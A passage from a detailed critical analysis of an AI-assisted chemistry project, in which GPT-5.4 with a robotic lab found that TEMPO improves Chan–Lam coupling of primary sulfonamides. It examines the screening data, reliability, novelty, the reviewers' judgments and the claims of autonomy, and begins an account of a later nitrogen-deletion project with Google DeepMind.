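His claim about what would have happened with fewer experiments is less certain. A laboratory with a tenth of the capacity could have kept all ten conditions, including TEMPO, and tested 50 pairs instead of 500. It would have lost TEMPO only if it had cut conditions instead of pairs. But TEMPO had already dropped out of one plan with the full budget of 5,000 reactions, so even that budget did not guarantee its inclusion.

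The large number of pairs probably did more to reveal TEMPO's effect than to get TEMPO onto the list. TEMPO didn't help every pair, so a chemist who tried it on two or three might have seen no improvement and given up. In its early work on the reaction, Patrick Lam's group had tested TEMPO on a few examples of each kind of partner and had seen only occasional gains.

### How much credit the model deserves

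A sceptic could argue that suggesting TEMPO was hardly an idea. Chemists often use it with copper, and anyone asked to list oxidants for a copper reaction might include it. On this view, the laboratory made the discovery by testing a sensible list that GPT-5.4 wrote.

A chemist who adds an unpromising control to an experiment and finds that it works better than everything else gets credit for a discovery, even if the reason for adding it was wrong. It would be odd to hold the model to a stricter standard, especially since the chemists on the project say that TEMPO surprised them.

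The second argument is better, but it supports crediting GPT-5.4 only for including TEMPO, not for foreseeing what TEMPO would do. As far as the record shows, people asked for new reaction conditions, and GPT-5.4 then chose to study oxidants and put TEMPO on the list without being told to. Choosing oxidants as the variable to change belongs to the fifth level of choice, and choosing TEMPO as a candidate belongs to the sixth. A good guess at the sixth level is less valuable when experiments are cheap, because the laboratory can also test many bad ones.

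Even at the sixth level, the model doesn't deserve all the credit. It proposed 20 mol% TEMPO and 1 mol% copper, but the first screen used 100 mol% TEMPO and 10 to 40 mol% copper, according to the condition tables from Rzymkowski and colleagues. Since yields generally rose with more TEMPO, the smaller amount might have hidden much of the effect. Neither company has explained whether Maria AI or a chemist increased the amount of TEMPO.

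## The laboratory tests and what they found

GPT-5.4 planned 5,000 reactions for the first round, and the laboratory ran 5,088. Almost every other number differs between the final plan in OpenAI's summary and the recipes in Rzymkowski and colleagues' supporting information.

| | GPT-5.4's final plan | First screen |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate pairs | 500 (50 boronic acids, 10 sulfonamides) | 96 (8 boronic acids, 12 sulfonamides) |
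| Recipes for each pair | 10 | 53 |
| Copper | 1 or 2 mol%, plus two references at 20 mol% | 10, 20 or 40 mol% |
| TEMPO | 20 mol% | 100 mol% (1 equivalent) |
| Oxidants | 6 | 10 |
| Solvents | DMSO and water | DMA, usually with dioxane or diglyme, and sometimes water |
| Boronic acid | 1.5 equivalents | 1.29 equivalents |
| Temperature | 55 °C | 60 °C (80 °C in one recipe) |

GPT-5.4 planned to test many pairs with few recipes, to map which pairs respond to which oxidants. The screen instead tested few pairs with many recipes, which suits a search for the best recipe. It also needed 20 starting materials instead of 60. Even so, one boronic acid and two sulfonamides ran out before the second screen, and the team had to replace them.

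The change in the amount of copper had the largest effect on what the experiment could test. GPT-5.4's hypothesis concerned reactions with 1 mol% copper or less, where air might restore the copper too slowly. The lowest amount in either screen was 2.5 mol%, used in the second.

It is unclear who made most of these changes. OpenAI writes that Maria AI turned the proposal into experimental grids with "slight corrections by humans", the largest of which was to avoid DMSO. Taken literally, this means Maria AI cut the 500 pairs to 96 and raised the copper at least tenfold, since both are bigger changes than a new solvent. But OpenAI doesn't say so directly, and a chemist who picked 20 starting materials from the stockroom might not consider that a correction. The preprint says only that the recipes drew on successful ones in the literature, mainly those of Gandhi and colleagues. Their bench recipe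 used 20 mol% copper, which would explain the increase.

Rzymkowski and colleagues report that TEMPO still helps with 2.5 to 10 mol% copper. The experiments GPT-5.4 originally planned might therefore have detected an effect, even with a fifth as much TEMPO as the first screen used.

### The first screen

Each of the 53 recipes ran once on each of the 96 pairs. Six recipes had no added oxidant, six had TEMPO, and the other 41 covered nine more oxidants. GPT-5.4 had deliberately removed two of those nine, hydrogen peroxide and Oxone, from its plan.

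Rzymkowski and colleagues ranked the recipes mainly by the share of reactions with an estimated yield above 30%, rather than by average yield. Medicinal chemists often need small amounts of many different molecules, so a recipe that usually gives enough product is more useful to them than one that gives a few excellent yields and many failures.

At 10 mol% copper, the average yield was 19.6% with TEMPO and 12.2% without an oxidant. With TEMPO, 26.6% of reactions yielded more than 30%, compared with 9.9% without an oxidant. These shares correspond to roughly 25 and 10 of the 96 pairs, but neither works out to a whole number, so a few readings may be missing.

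The two recipes in this comparison differ in base and solvent as well as TEMPO. The TEMPO recipe used potassium carbonate in DMA and diglyme, while the control used caesium fluoride in DMA and dioxane. These differences probably don't favour TEMPO. The laboratory also ran a control that matched the TEMPO recipe in everything except the TEMPO. According to the supporting information, the comparison shows the best 10 mol% recipe for each oxidant, so the matched control can't have ranked higher than the control shown.

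Among the other oxidants, NMO and tert-butyl peroxide gave about the same average yield as the control, or slightly more. The remaining seven, including benzoquinone, lowered the average yield substantially. TEMPO also ranked first when Rzymkowski and colleagues compared each oxidant at its best copper loading, with the control at 40 mol%.

Water may partly explain the poor results with four of the seven harmful oxidants. Every recipe with Selectfluor, Oxone, sodium percarbonate or ammonium persulfate contained some water, partly because several of these salts don't dissolve in the organic solvents, while the recipes without an oxidant had no added water. GPT-5.4's design was meant to prevent this problem by keeping the water content nearly constant across the oxidant recipes. The comparison between TEMPO and benzoquinone is easier to interpret, because the laboratory tested them in the same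 amount with the same base, solvents and copper.

### The second screen

Byrski told Buntz that GPT-5.4 reanalysed the data from the first screen and proposed the second. That screen used 52 recipes, 42 of them with TEMPO, on each of 96 pairs, for a total of 4,992 reactions.

The best recipe used 2 equivalents of TEMPO and 20 mol% copper. Its average yield was 25.2%, compared with 16.6% for a control with the same copper, base and solvents but no TEMPO. The number of pairs with yields above 30% rose from 15 of 96 (15.6%) without TEMPO to 36 (37.5%) with it. These figures come from OpenAI's announcement and are based on 192 of the 10,080 reactions.

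The share of pairs with yields above 30% more than doubled, although the average yield rose by only about half. This can happen with any threshold. For example, a rise from 28% to 32% adds a pair to the share, but a much larger rise from 5% to 25% doesn't.

To test how yield depends on dose, the screen also combined four copper loadings, from 2.5 to 20 mol%, with five TEMPO levels, from none to 2 equivalents, the lowest nonzero amount being 0.05. At most copper loadings, yield generally rose with more TEMPO. This trend across twenty recipes is better evidence than one good recipe, because a single dosing mistake wouldn't produce it. Extra copper without TEMPO also raised the yield, but much less.

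The highest yield in this grid came from the largest amounts of TEMPO and copper, so the optimum may lie outside the tested range. Using potassium phosphate as the base and replacing diglyme with butanol each showed early promise in recipes with less TEMPO and copper. Rzymkowski and colleagues left further work on the base and solvent for later, so the "optimized" recipe is probably not the best available.

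Two equivalents is also a lot of TEMPO. In one bench reaction, a single equivalent weighed 35 milligrams and the sulfonamide weighed 53, so two equivalents would weigh more than the sulfonamide. A manufacturer would face a high reagent cost and have a lot of material to remove afterwards.

A related compound, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, might reduce both problems. It costs much less because the plastics industry uses it on a large scale, and its extra –OH group lets chemists wash it out with water. At 1 equivalent and 10 mol% copper, it gave about the same yields as TEMPO, with slightly more deboronation. The preprint gives no result for it at the higher amounts used in the best recipe.

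Two other relatives of TEMPO did much worse. One has the same bulky ring but isn't a radical, so bulk alone doesn't explain the effect. The other, 4-oxo-TEMPO, is a stable radical like TEMPO, so that isn't enough either.

4-hydroxy-TEMPO may be the project's most practical finding. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning ends before the first laboratory results, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4, Maria AI or a chemist thought of testing the compound.

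### Seven boronic acids and ten sulfonamides

OpenAI writes that yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids and 83% of the sulfonamides. The screen included only 8 boronic acids and 12 sulfonamides, so these percentages correspond to 7 and 10 compounds.

The text of the preprint names only one exception of each kind, boronic acid B01 and sulfonamide S04. One exception among the boronic acids matches OpenAI's figure, but one among the sulfonamides would leave 11 of 12 improved, or 92%. Perhaps a second sulfonamide stayed level and OpenAI didn't count it as an improvement, in which case OpenAI counted more carefully. Outsiders can't check this against the individual yields without the raw data, and Byrski told Buntz there is currently no plan to release it.

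The percentages are based on averages. A boronic acid counts as improved if its average yield across the 12 sulfonamides rose at all, even if its yield with some of them fell. So the 88% doesn't mean that TEMPO improved 88% of the reactions.

If TEMPO did nothing and each average was equally likely to rise or fall, there would be about a 3.5% chance of at least 7 of 8 boronic acids improving, and about a 1.9% chance of at least 10 of 12 sulfonamides improving. The two counts come from the same reactions, so they aren't independent evidence, but they make it likely that TEMPO helps most substrates like these. Eight boronic acids are too few to estimate how many of the thousands that chemists use would benefit.

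Byrski described the results less precisely to XYZ, saying that the average yield was higher across 80% of the substrates and that "for more than half of them it more than doubled". The claim about doubling seems to come from the bench tests, where yields more than doubled for 8 of 14 pairs. In the second screen, the overall average yield rose by about half.

Some substrates remained difficult even with TEMPO. B01 and B07 each carry a basic amine, and both gave poor yields, possibly because the amine binds to the copper and deactivates it. B02 has the same amine as B01, but next to the boron, and its yield averaged 21%. Rzymkowski and colleagues suggest that the amine there may hold the copper close to the bond that has to break.

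### Fourteen pairs by hand

Chemists then tested 14 pairs by hand in two sets, using about 560 times as much sulfonamide per reaction as in the screens. They measured each product's signal against that of caffeine, which they added as a reference. Different products absorb light differently, so the ratios in the table can be compared only within a row.

| Set and pair | Boronic acid | Ratio without TEMPO | Ratio with TEMPO | Change |
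|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, 1 | Electron-poor (fluoropyridine) | 0.50 | 1.87 | 3.7 times |
| First set, 2 | Electron-poor (trifluoromethylpyridine) | 2.26 | 7.21 | 3.2 times |
| First set, 3 | Phenylboronic acid | 2.60 | 2.12 | 0.8 times |
| First set, 4 | Electron-poor (chloropyridine) | 2.19 | 6.63 | 3.0 times |
| Second set, 1 | Electron-poor | 0.79 | 2.17 | 2.7 times |
| Second set, 2 | Electron-poor | 2.00 | 3.23 | 1.6 times |
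| Second set, 3 | Electron-poor | 2.00 | 3.57 | 1.8 times |
| Second set, 4 | Electron-rich | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.9 times |
| Second set, 5 | Electron-rich | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.2 times |
| Second set, 6 | Electron-poor | 1.03 | 2.17 | 2.1 times |
| Second set, 7 | Electron-poor | 1.30 | 3.85 | 3.0 times |
| Second set, 8 | Electron-poor | 0.42 | 7.69 | 18 times |
| Second set, 9 | Electron-rich | 7.14 | 12.50 | 1.8 times |
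| Second set, 10 | Electron-poor | 1.69 | 3.57 | 2.1 times |

The table confirms OpenAI's count: 11 of the 14 pairs improved, 8 of them more than twofold.

The chemists chose the four pairs in the first set because those pairs had given relatively high yields with TEMPO in the screen. They reran each reaction with and without TEMPO, so this set is a reasonable test of whether the effect is real. It provides little evidence of how common the effect is, because they left out the pairs that still gave low yields with TEMPO.

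In the first set, the amount of copper also differed, with 10 mol% in the reactions with TEMPO and 40 mol% in the controls, because those were the best loadings for each in the first screen. It is useful for a chemist choosing between the two recipes to know that the one with TEMPO can work better with a quarter of the copper. But if the extra copper in the controls harmed some pairs, perhaps by destroying boronic acid, part of the improvement isn't due to TEMPO.

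For these four pairs, the chemists also purified the products and measured yields by NMR, a more direct method. The yields rose from 10% to 33%, from 27% to 59% and from 36% to 99% for three pairs, and fell from 49% to 42% for the pair with phenylboronic acid. These yields support the screen's results and are much higher than its averages. However, the gains are smaller than the signal ratios suggest. For the second pair, the ratio rose by a factor of 3.2, but the NMR yield rose by a factor of only 2.2.

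In the first set, the ratios overstated the three improvements by 10% to 46%. The preprint gives no NMR yields for the second set, where two pairs improved only 2.1-fold. If the ratios overstated those two improvements by even 10%, both would fall below twofold, so the count of eight is less certain than the count of eleven.

The second set is the better test in other respects, because both versions of each reaction had 20 mol% copper and nine of the ten boronic acids were new to the project. Eight of the ten pairs improved. But the chemists used only two sulfonamides, so the set tests a range of boronic acids much better than a range of sulfonamides.

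All ten electron-poor boronic acids across the two sets did better with TEMPO, but only one of the other four did. The second screen also showed the largest gains with electron-poor acids. OpenAI describes the 14 pairs as representative, but a set with more electron-rich acids would probably have had a lower success rate. For a chemist with an electron-poor boronic acid, the bench results are more encouraging than the overall rate of 11 of 14.

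The preprint lists 2 equivalents of TEMPO for the second set, but the written procedure in the supporting information lists 1 equivalent and the matching weight. Anyone who wants to repeat the second set will have to ask which amount to use.

### How reliable the yields are

To estimate a yield from the light a mixture absorbs, the laboratory had to know how strongly each product absorbs. Gandhi and colleagues made 64 products in advance and used them to calibrate their instruments. Rzymkowski and colleagues instead predicted the absorption with a confidential quantum-chemical calculation, which is much less work.

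A wrong prediction affects the comparison with TEMPO less than it affects the yields themselves. If the calculation made a product look a third less abundant than it is, true yields of 30% and 45% would appear as 20% and 30%. The improvement would still be 1.5 times, but the average would be too low, and neither reaction would count as above 30%. Byrski also told Buntz that yields at the microlitre scale tend to be lower than in larger reactions.

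Within each screen, the laboratory seems to have run each combination of pair and recipe only once, whereas Gandhi and colleagues collected their main data in triplicate. The laboratory reanalysed the mixtures from the best TEMPO recipe and its controls with a slower method and reached the same conclusions, but this checked only the measurements, not whether the reactions would give the same results if repeated.

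Four recipes appear in both screens, including the first screen's best TEMPO recipe and its matched control. Seven boronic acids and ten sulfonamides also appear in both, which makes 70 shared pairs and, across the four recipes, 280 repeated reactions. Comparing the yields of these reactions would be a better check because it would show how much the results vary from one run to the next, but only the two companies can do this while the raw data remain private.

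Picking the best of 52 recipes and reporting its yield from the same data tends to exaggerate the yield, because random error has often helped the top recipe. The exaggeration is probably small here. If random error shifts each reading by about 10 percentage points, averaging over 96 pairs reduces the error to about 1 point, and the luckiest of 52 equally good recipes would look a little over 2 points better than it is. TEMPO's gain was larger than that, at 8.6 points.

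A lack of oxygen in the controls may also have made TEMPO look better than it was. Staff loaded the plates in an argon-filled box and sealed them in ordinary air, so some argon may have stayed in the wells. But at the bench, a needle through the cap let air into each vial and TEMPO still helped most pairs, so a lack of oxygen can't be the whole explanation.

A more serious limit is that neither screen included a control in 1,2-dichloroethane, the solvent in which Gandhi and colleagues got high yields for all 22 of their main sulfonamides. The two recipes closest to their bench recipe used potassium tert-butoxide, butanol and water, but ran in air rather than pure oxygen, and the preprint doesn't discuss the results. The averages in the two studies aren't comparable, because the substrates differ. The experiments show that TEMPO improves the reaction in DMA and diglyme, but not that the new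 recipe is better than the best published one.

The preprint also gives no figures for how often a second ring attached to the nitrogen, although GPT-5.4's plan included measuring this in every reaction. A chemist choosing a method would want to know whether TEMPO makes a second attachment more or less common.

### What TEMPO seems to be doing

GPT-5.4 had predicted that NMO or benzoquinone would rescue reactions with very little copper, but in the first screen NMO did little and benzoquinone lowered the yield. This suggests that with 10 mol% copper, adding a mild oxidant isn't generally enough. It doesn't refute the prediction, because the screens never used 1 mol% copper or less.

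The model had also worked out what some combinations of results with TEMPO and benzoquinone would mean, but not the one the laboratory found, in which TEMPO helped and benzoquinone hurt.

The dose response doesn't fit GPT-5.4's idea of TEMPO as a reusable mediator very well. If TEMPO were reused, a small amount should give most of the increase in yield, but yields generally kept rising with more TEMPO, up to 2 equivalents. The reaction also doesn't seem to be running out of TEMPO. Each TEMPO molecule can take up at least one electron, and forming each product molecule releases two, so 1 equivalent could support a 50% yield without oxygen. The average yields were far below that.

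Rzymkowski and colleagues suggest that TEMPO may work by protecting the boronic acid, though they want further studies to confirm it. The best clue is that, with 20 mol% copper, the estimated yield of deboronation products fell from 37.3% without TEMPO to 30.2% with 2 equivalents. In the first screen, strong oxidants often increased deboronation.

Protection is unlikely to be the full explanation. Each reaction started with 129 boronic acid molecules for every 100 sulfonamide molecules. If deboronation destroyed about 37 of them, about 92 remained, and only about 17 ended up in the product. So on average, this side reaction left plenty of boronic acid. Some pairs may still have lost nearly all of theirs, and other side reactions also use it up, including protodeboronation, for which the preprint gives no figures.

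The drop in deboronation could also be a result of better coupling rather than its cause. If TEMPO speeds up the coupling, boronic acid that would have turned into phenol becomes product first, so deboronation would fall even if TEMPO did nothing to protect the acid.

Another possibility is that GPT-5.4's original idea was partly right. Rzymkowski and colleagues note that when oxygen restores the copper, it may leave peroxides behind, and these can attack boronic acid. If TEMPO restores some of the copper in place of oxygen, fewer peroxides should form, which would explain both the extra product and the lower deboronation. GPT-5.4 would then have been right to focus on how the copper is restored, but the problem with air would be the damage from peroxides rather than slow restoration of the copper.

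The screens don't show which explanation is right, because the laboratory analysed each reaction only after 18 hours. Sampling a few reactions every few minutes would help. If TEMPO protects the boronic acid, phenol should form more slowly from the start, before much of the acid has coupled. If TEMPO only speeds up the coupling, phenol should form at the usual rate at first and more slowly later, as less boronic acid remains.

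## What the authors claimed and how outside chemists judged it

OpenAI and Molecule.one say that the TEMPO result is new and that the work behind it was nearly autonomous. Any chemist can check the novelty against the literature, but the two companies hold most of the evidence about autonomy. Molecule.one also calls the project a first for organic chemistry, a claim that depends largely on what counts as a discovery.

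### Earlier uses of TEMPO

Rzymkowski and colleagues acknowledge that Patrick Lam, for whom the reaction is partly named, had already tried TEMPO in early work, citing papers from 1998 and 2001. It only occasionally did better than oxygen, so chemists settled on air. Those who later tried other oxidants mostly used bulky peroxides.

The preprint identifies only two later studies that deliberately used TEMPO or a close relative to develop a method. In 2016, Bao and Tranmer ran the coupling over solid copper in continuous flow. In 2025, Li, Han and Zhang joined aminopyridines to boronic acids using 4-hydroxy-TEMPO as the oxidant. So the cheaper substitute from the second screen also had a precedent in a related copper reaction.

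Rzymkowski and colleagues claim the first broad test of TEMPO in Chan–Lam coupling, and the first report that it improves the coupling of primary sulfonamides "relative to ambient-air oxidation alone". The second claim is carefully worded, since it would still be true if someone had already used TEMPO with a sulfonamide but never compared it with air. They are less consistent about TEMPO's effect on deboronation, which they call a "previously unreported role" in their list of contributions and a "previously underexplored role" in their conclusions.

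Byrski told Buntz that Molecule.one had searched the literature thoroughly with standard tools such as CAS SciFinder, a large database of chemical papers and patents. A search like that should find any published method built around TEMPO, though it could easily miss a single TEMPO run in a paper's supporting information. One such run wouldn't undermine the claim to the first broad test.

The novelty of the result depends heavily on the substrate class. Lam's group had already seen TEMPO occasionally help Chan–Lam coupling, so what was new in 2026 was the finding that it helps primary sulfonamides. If the project had kept the ordinary amines in GPT-5.4's first plan, its 10,080 reactions might have done little more than repeat an old experiment more thoroughly.

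### Discovery or optimisation?

The work was an optimisation, meaning that it found better settings for something chemists already did. They already knew the reaction, the catalyst, both kinds of starting material and the additive. The laboratory varied the amounts, ranked the recipes and kept the best one, which still gives yields of 30% or less for most pairs of starting materials. Rzymkowski and colleagues write of an "extensive optimization campaign" and never call the result a discovery in the preprint.

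Chemists had also improved sulfonamide couplings before. Vantourout, Li and colleagues, in *Mechanistic insight enables practical, scalable, room temperature Chan–Lam N-arylation of N-aryl sulfonamides*, studied how the reaction works and used what they learned to find a better copper catalyst. The TEMPO preprint doesn't cite this paper, which bears directly on how much of the problem remained unsolved.

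The first argument for calling the result a discovery is that few people expected it. Air had been the usual oxidant for decades, the chemists on the project were surprised, and GPT-5.4 had rated other oxidants higher than TEMPO. It is also strange that adding TEMPO, itself an oxidant, reduced the oxidation of the boronic acid to phenol.

Suppose doctors once tried a drug on a few patients with mixed results, and a trial of thousands later shows that it helps people with one form of the disease. Most of us would call that a discovery, even though the drug was old. Finding the best dose in a further trial would be an optimisation.

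The TEMPO project made a modest discovery, that TEMPO helps while most other oxidants don't, and an optimisation, settling on 2 equivalents of TEMPO with 20 mol% copper. The discovery would become more important if chemists worked out why TEMPO helps, because the explanation might apply to other couplings. OpenAI writes that the work doesn't yet establish why it helps.

### What the reviewers judged

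OpenAI shared the results with independent experts on 4 June and announced them on 17 June, so the review took at most 13 days. According to OpenAI, four external chemists reviewed the preprint and supported its view that the result was "novel and worth sharing with the scientific community". Byrski told Buntz that the chemists had confirmed the result "meets the novelty criteria for publication". Of the three accounts, only Jastrzębski's mentions impact; he writes that the chemists judged the result "impactful and novel". The companies haven't published the reviews, so outsiders can't tell which summary is most accurate.

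OpenAI doesn't name the reviewers, but they are probably the four chemists thanked for feedback in the preprint's acknowledgements: Timothy Cernak, Mikołaj Chromiński, Abigail Doyle and Patrick Lam. If so, they were very good judges of novelty, because Lam had tried TEMPO himself and Doyle had led the study by Gandhi and colleagues that supplied the starting recipes. But the companies presumably picked the reviewers themselves, whereas at a journal the editor normally does.

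OpenAI published one comment, from Cernak, a medicinal chemist at the University of Michigan. He praises "exceptionally mild conditions", "a practical oxidant" and "a nicely general substrate scope". This seems generous. The reaction takes 18 hours at 60 °C, which is mild for organic chemistry, but Chan–Lam coupling can run at room temperature. Only 36 of 96 substrate pairs gave yields above 30%, and Rzymkowski and colleagues call the results "strongly substrate-dependent". Cernak also calls it a "new reaction", but the preprint describes better conditions for a known one.

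Byrski told Buntz that the method's "very broad substrate scope" makes it immediately usable in drug discovery. But OpenAI lists defining the substrate scope among the work still to do.

The review is much weaker evidence about who had the ideas. Neither the preprint nor its supporting information mentions GPT-5.4 or Maria. Cernak clearly knew AI was involved, since he also praises the combination of modern AI with high-throughput experiments. But OpenAI doesn't report showing the reviewers the prompts or the model's reasoning, and without those the reviewers could not check who chose the problem.

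In early December 2026, the list of papers on Molecule.one's home page did not include the TEMPO work, though the page listed talks about the project in Gothenburg, Amsterdam and Warsaw in November. It mentioned no replication by another laboratory and no criticism, but a company's home page is a poor place to look for either, so both may exist.

OpenAI calls independent replication the "stronger test". A first attempt would be cheap. The team bought its materials from ordinary suppliers and published the bench procedure, and another laboratory could repeat the first four bench pairs, with and without TEMPO, in eight small vials heated overnight. This would test whether the effect is real, but not how common it is.

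### How near is "near-autonomous"?

OpenAI names these human tasks:

| What people did | Could it change what the project studied? |
|---|---|
| Wrote the prompts that set research directions | Yes |
| Wrote the prompt for grading proposals | Yes, by changing which proposals ranked highest |
| Steered GPT-5.4 between phases | Yes, and it did |
| Chose four proposals for the laboratory | Yes |
| Reviewed and corrected the experimental plans | Somewhat: they removed a solvent |
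| Prepared reagents and other supplies | No |
| Repeated key reactions by hand | No, though a failure would have cast doubt on the result |

Having people prepare the reagents does little to reduce the AI's autonomy, since a professor can run a research programme without doing any lab work. But professors usually decide what their programme is about, and in this project people made or shaped that decision at several points.

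The steering is the hardest part to weigh. The request to explore other conditions contained almost no chemistry, and a supervisor who made it to a student wouldn't expect credit for the student's idea. But it had a large effect, because it moved the project away from boric acid and fluoride. GPT-5.4 might have reached oxidants without help in another run, but nobody has published such a run.

OpenAI's label is fair as long as its explanation is included. The company states that the work doesn't show an AI independently running a chemistry research programme from end to end.

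Byrski was less cautious, telling XYZ that the project reached "the highest level of AI autonomy in science to date". There is no agreed scale for ranking autonomy, and a system that tunes temperatures for a month without human contact might rank higher on some scales. The Chan–Lam project let the AI make more interesting decisions than that, but people intervened more often.

### Who gets the credit in the preprint

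The preprint has 22 human authors, three of whom work at OpenAI. They present the central idea as their own: "We therefore asked whether mild redox additives could improve the balance" between restoring the copper and destroying the boronic acid. In its announcement, OpenAI says GPT-5.4 suggested trying mild oxidants.

Scientific publishers generally don't accept AI systems as authors, so it is unremarkable that the preprint lists none. But the authors also left the AI's part out of the methods and the acknowledgements, where they could have described it. Someone who read only the preprint would conclude that chemists had read the literature, noticed that TEMPO was neglected and decided to try it on sulfonamides.

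This omission is odd because the two companies' main news was that an AI had the idea. They may have wanted chemists to focus on the chemistry, or they may have followed the usual style of a chemistry paper. Scientists conventionally write "we", so the paper is not evidence for or against the claim that the AI chose the problem.

### A first for organic chemistry?

*GPT发AI原创新成果了* (听雨, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that Jastrzębski called the result the first near-autonomous AI discovery in organic chemistry. The restriction to organic chemistry matters because the robot Adam has a strong claim to an earlier discovery, from its 2009 work on yeast genes. The word "discovery" matters too, since the software in the 2022 Suzuki coupling search also selected experiments for robots to run.

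The Suzuki search is a stronger challenge to Jastrzębski's claim. Its recipe doubled the average yield of a standard benchmark, while TEMPO raised the average by about half over its control. If a better yield is enough to count as a discovery, the Suzuki team made one four years earlier. Jastrzębski's claim is easier to defend if a discovery has to begin with the machine's idea, because GPT-5.4 itself added TEMPO to the list of options, whereas people chose the options for the Suzuki search.

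On that narrower reading the claim is plausible but hard to verify, because drug companies don't publish all their laboratory work. OpenAI makes no such claim in its announcement and calls the result "one early example". Molecule.one seems to think a bigger first is still to come. The TEMPO result is not a new reaction class, and in October 2026 the company published a post about "accelerating towards" the discovery of one by AI agents.

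### The other three proposals

The results of GPT-5.4's other three proposals could show whether OAI-M1-03 was a lucky exception. OpenAI reported in June that the laboratory had "experimentally proven" OAI-M1-02 and OAI-M1-04 and disproved OAI-M1-01, with analysis still under way.

Byrski later gave XYZ a more cautious count. One hypothesis had failed, one was confirmed and published, and another remained undisclosed. The fourth needed a few more data points before the company could confirm it with "complete confidence". The interview is undated but took place after the TEMPO results came out, so OpenAI was probably premature in calling one of the proposals "proven". In December, Molecule.one's home page listed no paper or post that the company identified with any of the three.

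Even if three of the four proposals succeeded, the sample is small. If each proposal had an even chance of working, at least three would succeed 31% of the time. The count also depends on how success is defined. The laboratory never tested GPT-5.4's hypothesis for OAI-M1-03 at the low copper levels it was meant for. If that proposal counts as a success, then any good result from the experiment is enough, which is an easier standard to meet than confirming a prediction.

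### How the claim grew in the press

OpenAI's announcement is ambiguous about who picked the reaction. In the QbitAI article, 听雨 writes that the team left it entirely to the system to decide which reaction to improve and how, but later reports that scientists wrote the prompts, selected the four proposals and made important decisions throughout. Readers who stop after the first few paragraphs will believe that the AI chose Chan–Lam coupling, which the published evidence doesn't support.

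XYZ instead broadened the claim about autonomy. It quoted Byrski as saying the work had no "critical role for humans" but didn't mention the people who wrote the prompts or the chemists who selected the proposals. It did include an outside expert who considers human decision-making essential, but that expert was discussing AI in pharmaceuticals generally, not this project.

Buntz's article is more careful. He says that people were still involved and quotes Byrski's division of labour in full, beginning with the scientists who wrote the prompts. But he also prints Byrski's statement that GPT-5.4 "proposed the research topic" without asking whether the prompts had already named the reaction.

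## The second project, with Google DeepMind, in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, five months after the TEMPO announcement, a second Molecule.one project became public, this time with Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm. The companies had connected Google's Gemini 4 Argon model to Maria. Their result, G-M1-001-RA, is a way to join two common kinds of starting material with a carbon–carbon bond in a single vessel. The work took 31 days, from 2 October to 1 November, and the teams describe it in a preprint, *Near Autonomous Discovery of One-pot Carbon–Carbon Bond Formation*.

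According to WATTBA's *AI vindt met robotlab in een maand een nieuwe reactie voor medicijnmoleculen* (2026), a Dutch news report, the AI received an open assignment to think up a new, useful reaction and test it. If this account is complete, the AI chose the reaction class itself, whereas people probably chose it in the Chan–Lam project.

### Joining two molecules and removing the nitrogen

The process combines two reactions. The first, reductive amination, is among the most common in drug research. It joins an amine, here a molecule with an –NH2 group, to an aldehyde, which has a –CHO group. The second, nitrogen deletion, is much newer. It removes the nitrogen linking the two halves and joins the carbons on either side of it.

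Mark Levin's group at the University of Chicago had already developed a reagent for nitrogen deletion, as Chemistry World reported. With a reagent of that kind, the full sequence would go like this:

1. The amine's nitrogen attaches to the aldehyde's carbon and water leaves, which creates a carbon–nitrogen double bond.
2. A reducing agent adds hydrogen and turns the double bond into a single one. The product is a secondary amine, whose nitrogen has a carbon on each side and one hydrogen.
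3. The deletion reagent gives this nitrogen a second nitrogen atom as a partner.
4. The two nitrogens leave together as nitrogen gas. Each of the carbons they leave behind has an unpaired electron, and the carbons bond to each other before they can drift apart.

Benzylamine and benzaldehyde are a simple example. Each has a benzene ring with one extra carbon attached. Reductive amination joins them into dibenzylamine, which has a mass of about 197. Nitrogen deletion then turns that into two benzene rings joined by a two-carbon chain, with a mass of about 182. The difference of 15 is the lost nitrogen and its hydrogen, so a mass spectrometer can show whether the sequence finished or stopped after the first step.

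Chemists call a precise change to a molecule's core framework skeletal editing, and the preprint describes it as a holy grail of the field. The practical appeal is that suppliers sell many amines and aldehydes, and a chemist who can run both steps in one vessel doesn't have to purify the material in between. The drawback is that the solvent and leftovers from the first step remain during the second and must be compatible with the deletion reagent.

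Both halves of the process existed before October 2026, so it is a new combination rather than a new way of forming a bond. The trade site chemeurope.com calls it a "process" in its headline, *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, which seems more accurate than WATTBA's "reaction".

### What people asked for

*Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the fullest account of the request. The companies asked Gemini and Maria for several new ideas, much as a professor would advise a graduate student. They wanted to know whether an AI could produce scientifically or commercially valuable ideas, because scientists had supplied the starting idea for earlier robotic laboratories.

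The team also suggested that the AI consider new reagents that could make a new reaction possible, and it required a protocol that runs in one vessel. Three days later the AI had its idea and a detailed experimental plan.

The suggestion about reagents matters a great deal, but neither news report quotes it. If the chemists had named nitrogen-deletion reagents as an example, the rest of the idea would be a fairly short step. Levin's original reagent works on secondary amines, and reductive amination is a standard way to make them. According to Chemistry World, at least one of the carbons next to the nitrogen also needs a neighbour that stabilises an unpaired electron, such as a benzene ring. An aldehyde attached to a benzene ring supplies that neighbour. Anyone who starts from the reagent and has to use one vessel would probably think of doing reductive amination before the nitrogen deletion.

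But if the chemists said only that new reagents were worth exploring, the AI had to search a large literature, pick one reagent from hundreds, work out what it could be combined with, and judge that the products would be worth having. That would be a bigger choice than picking primary sulfonamides within a reaction someone else had named.

These reagents weren't obscure. In a later paper on improved versions, Levin writes that their use "has been expanding", though the existing ones work on a limited range of molecules. A chemist or a language model listing promising new reagents in 2026 could easily have included them. Neither news report identifies the reagent the project used.

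The word "open" doesn't settle the matter either, because Jastrzębski described the Chan–Lam project as having "a highly open-ended research objective" even though, by his own account, that objective already specified the reaction. WATTBA describes the second request more specifically, saying that people asked for a new reaction without specifying which one. But this is a journalist's paraphrase, and one extra sentence in the real prompt could change its meaning.

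### Who picked the winning idea

WATTBA refers to the idea "that won", and the companies had asked for several, so there was presumably some kind of contest. The two news reports don't cover how many ideas the AI produced, who or what ranked them, or whether a chemist made the final choice. For the Chan–Lam project, OpenAI at least outlined how the problem was selected.

The AI finished its idea and plan around 5 October, and Maria laid out the first experiments on 12 October. The week between is unexplained. The team may have spent it ordering chemicals or checking them for hazards, which WATTBA says the chemists did. They may also have been choosing between ideas.

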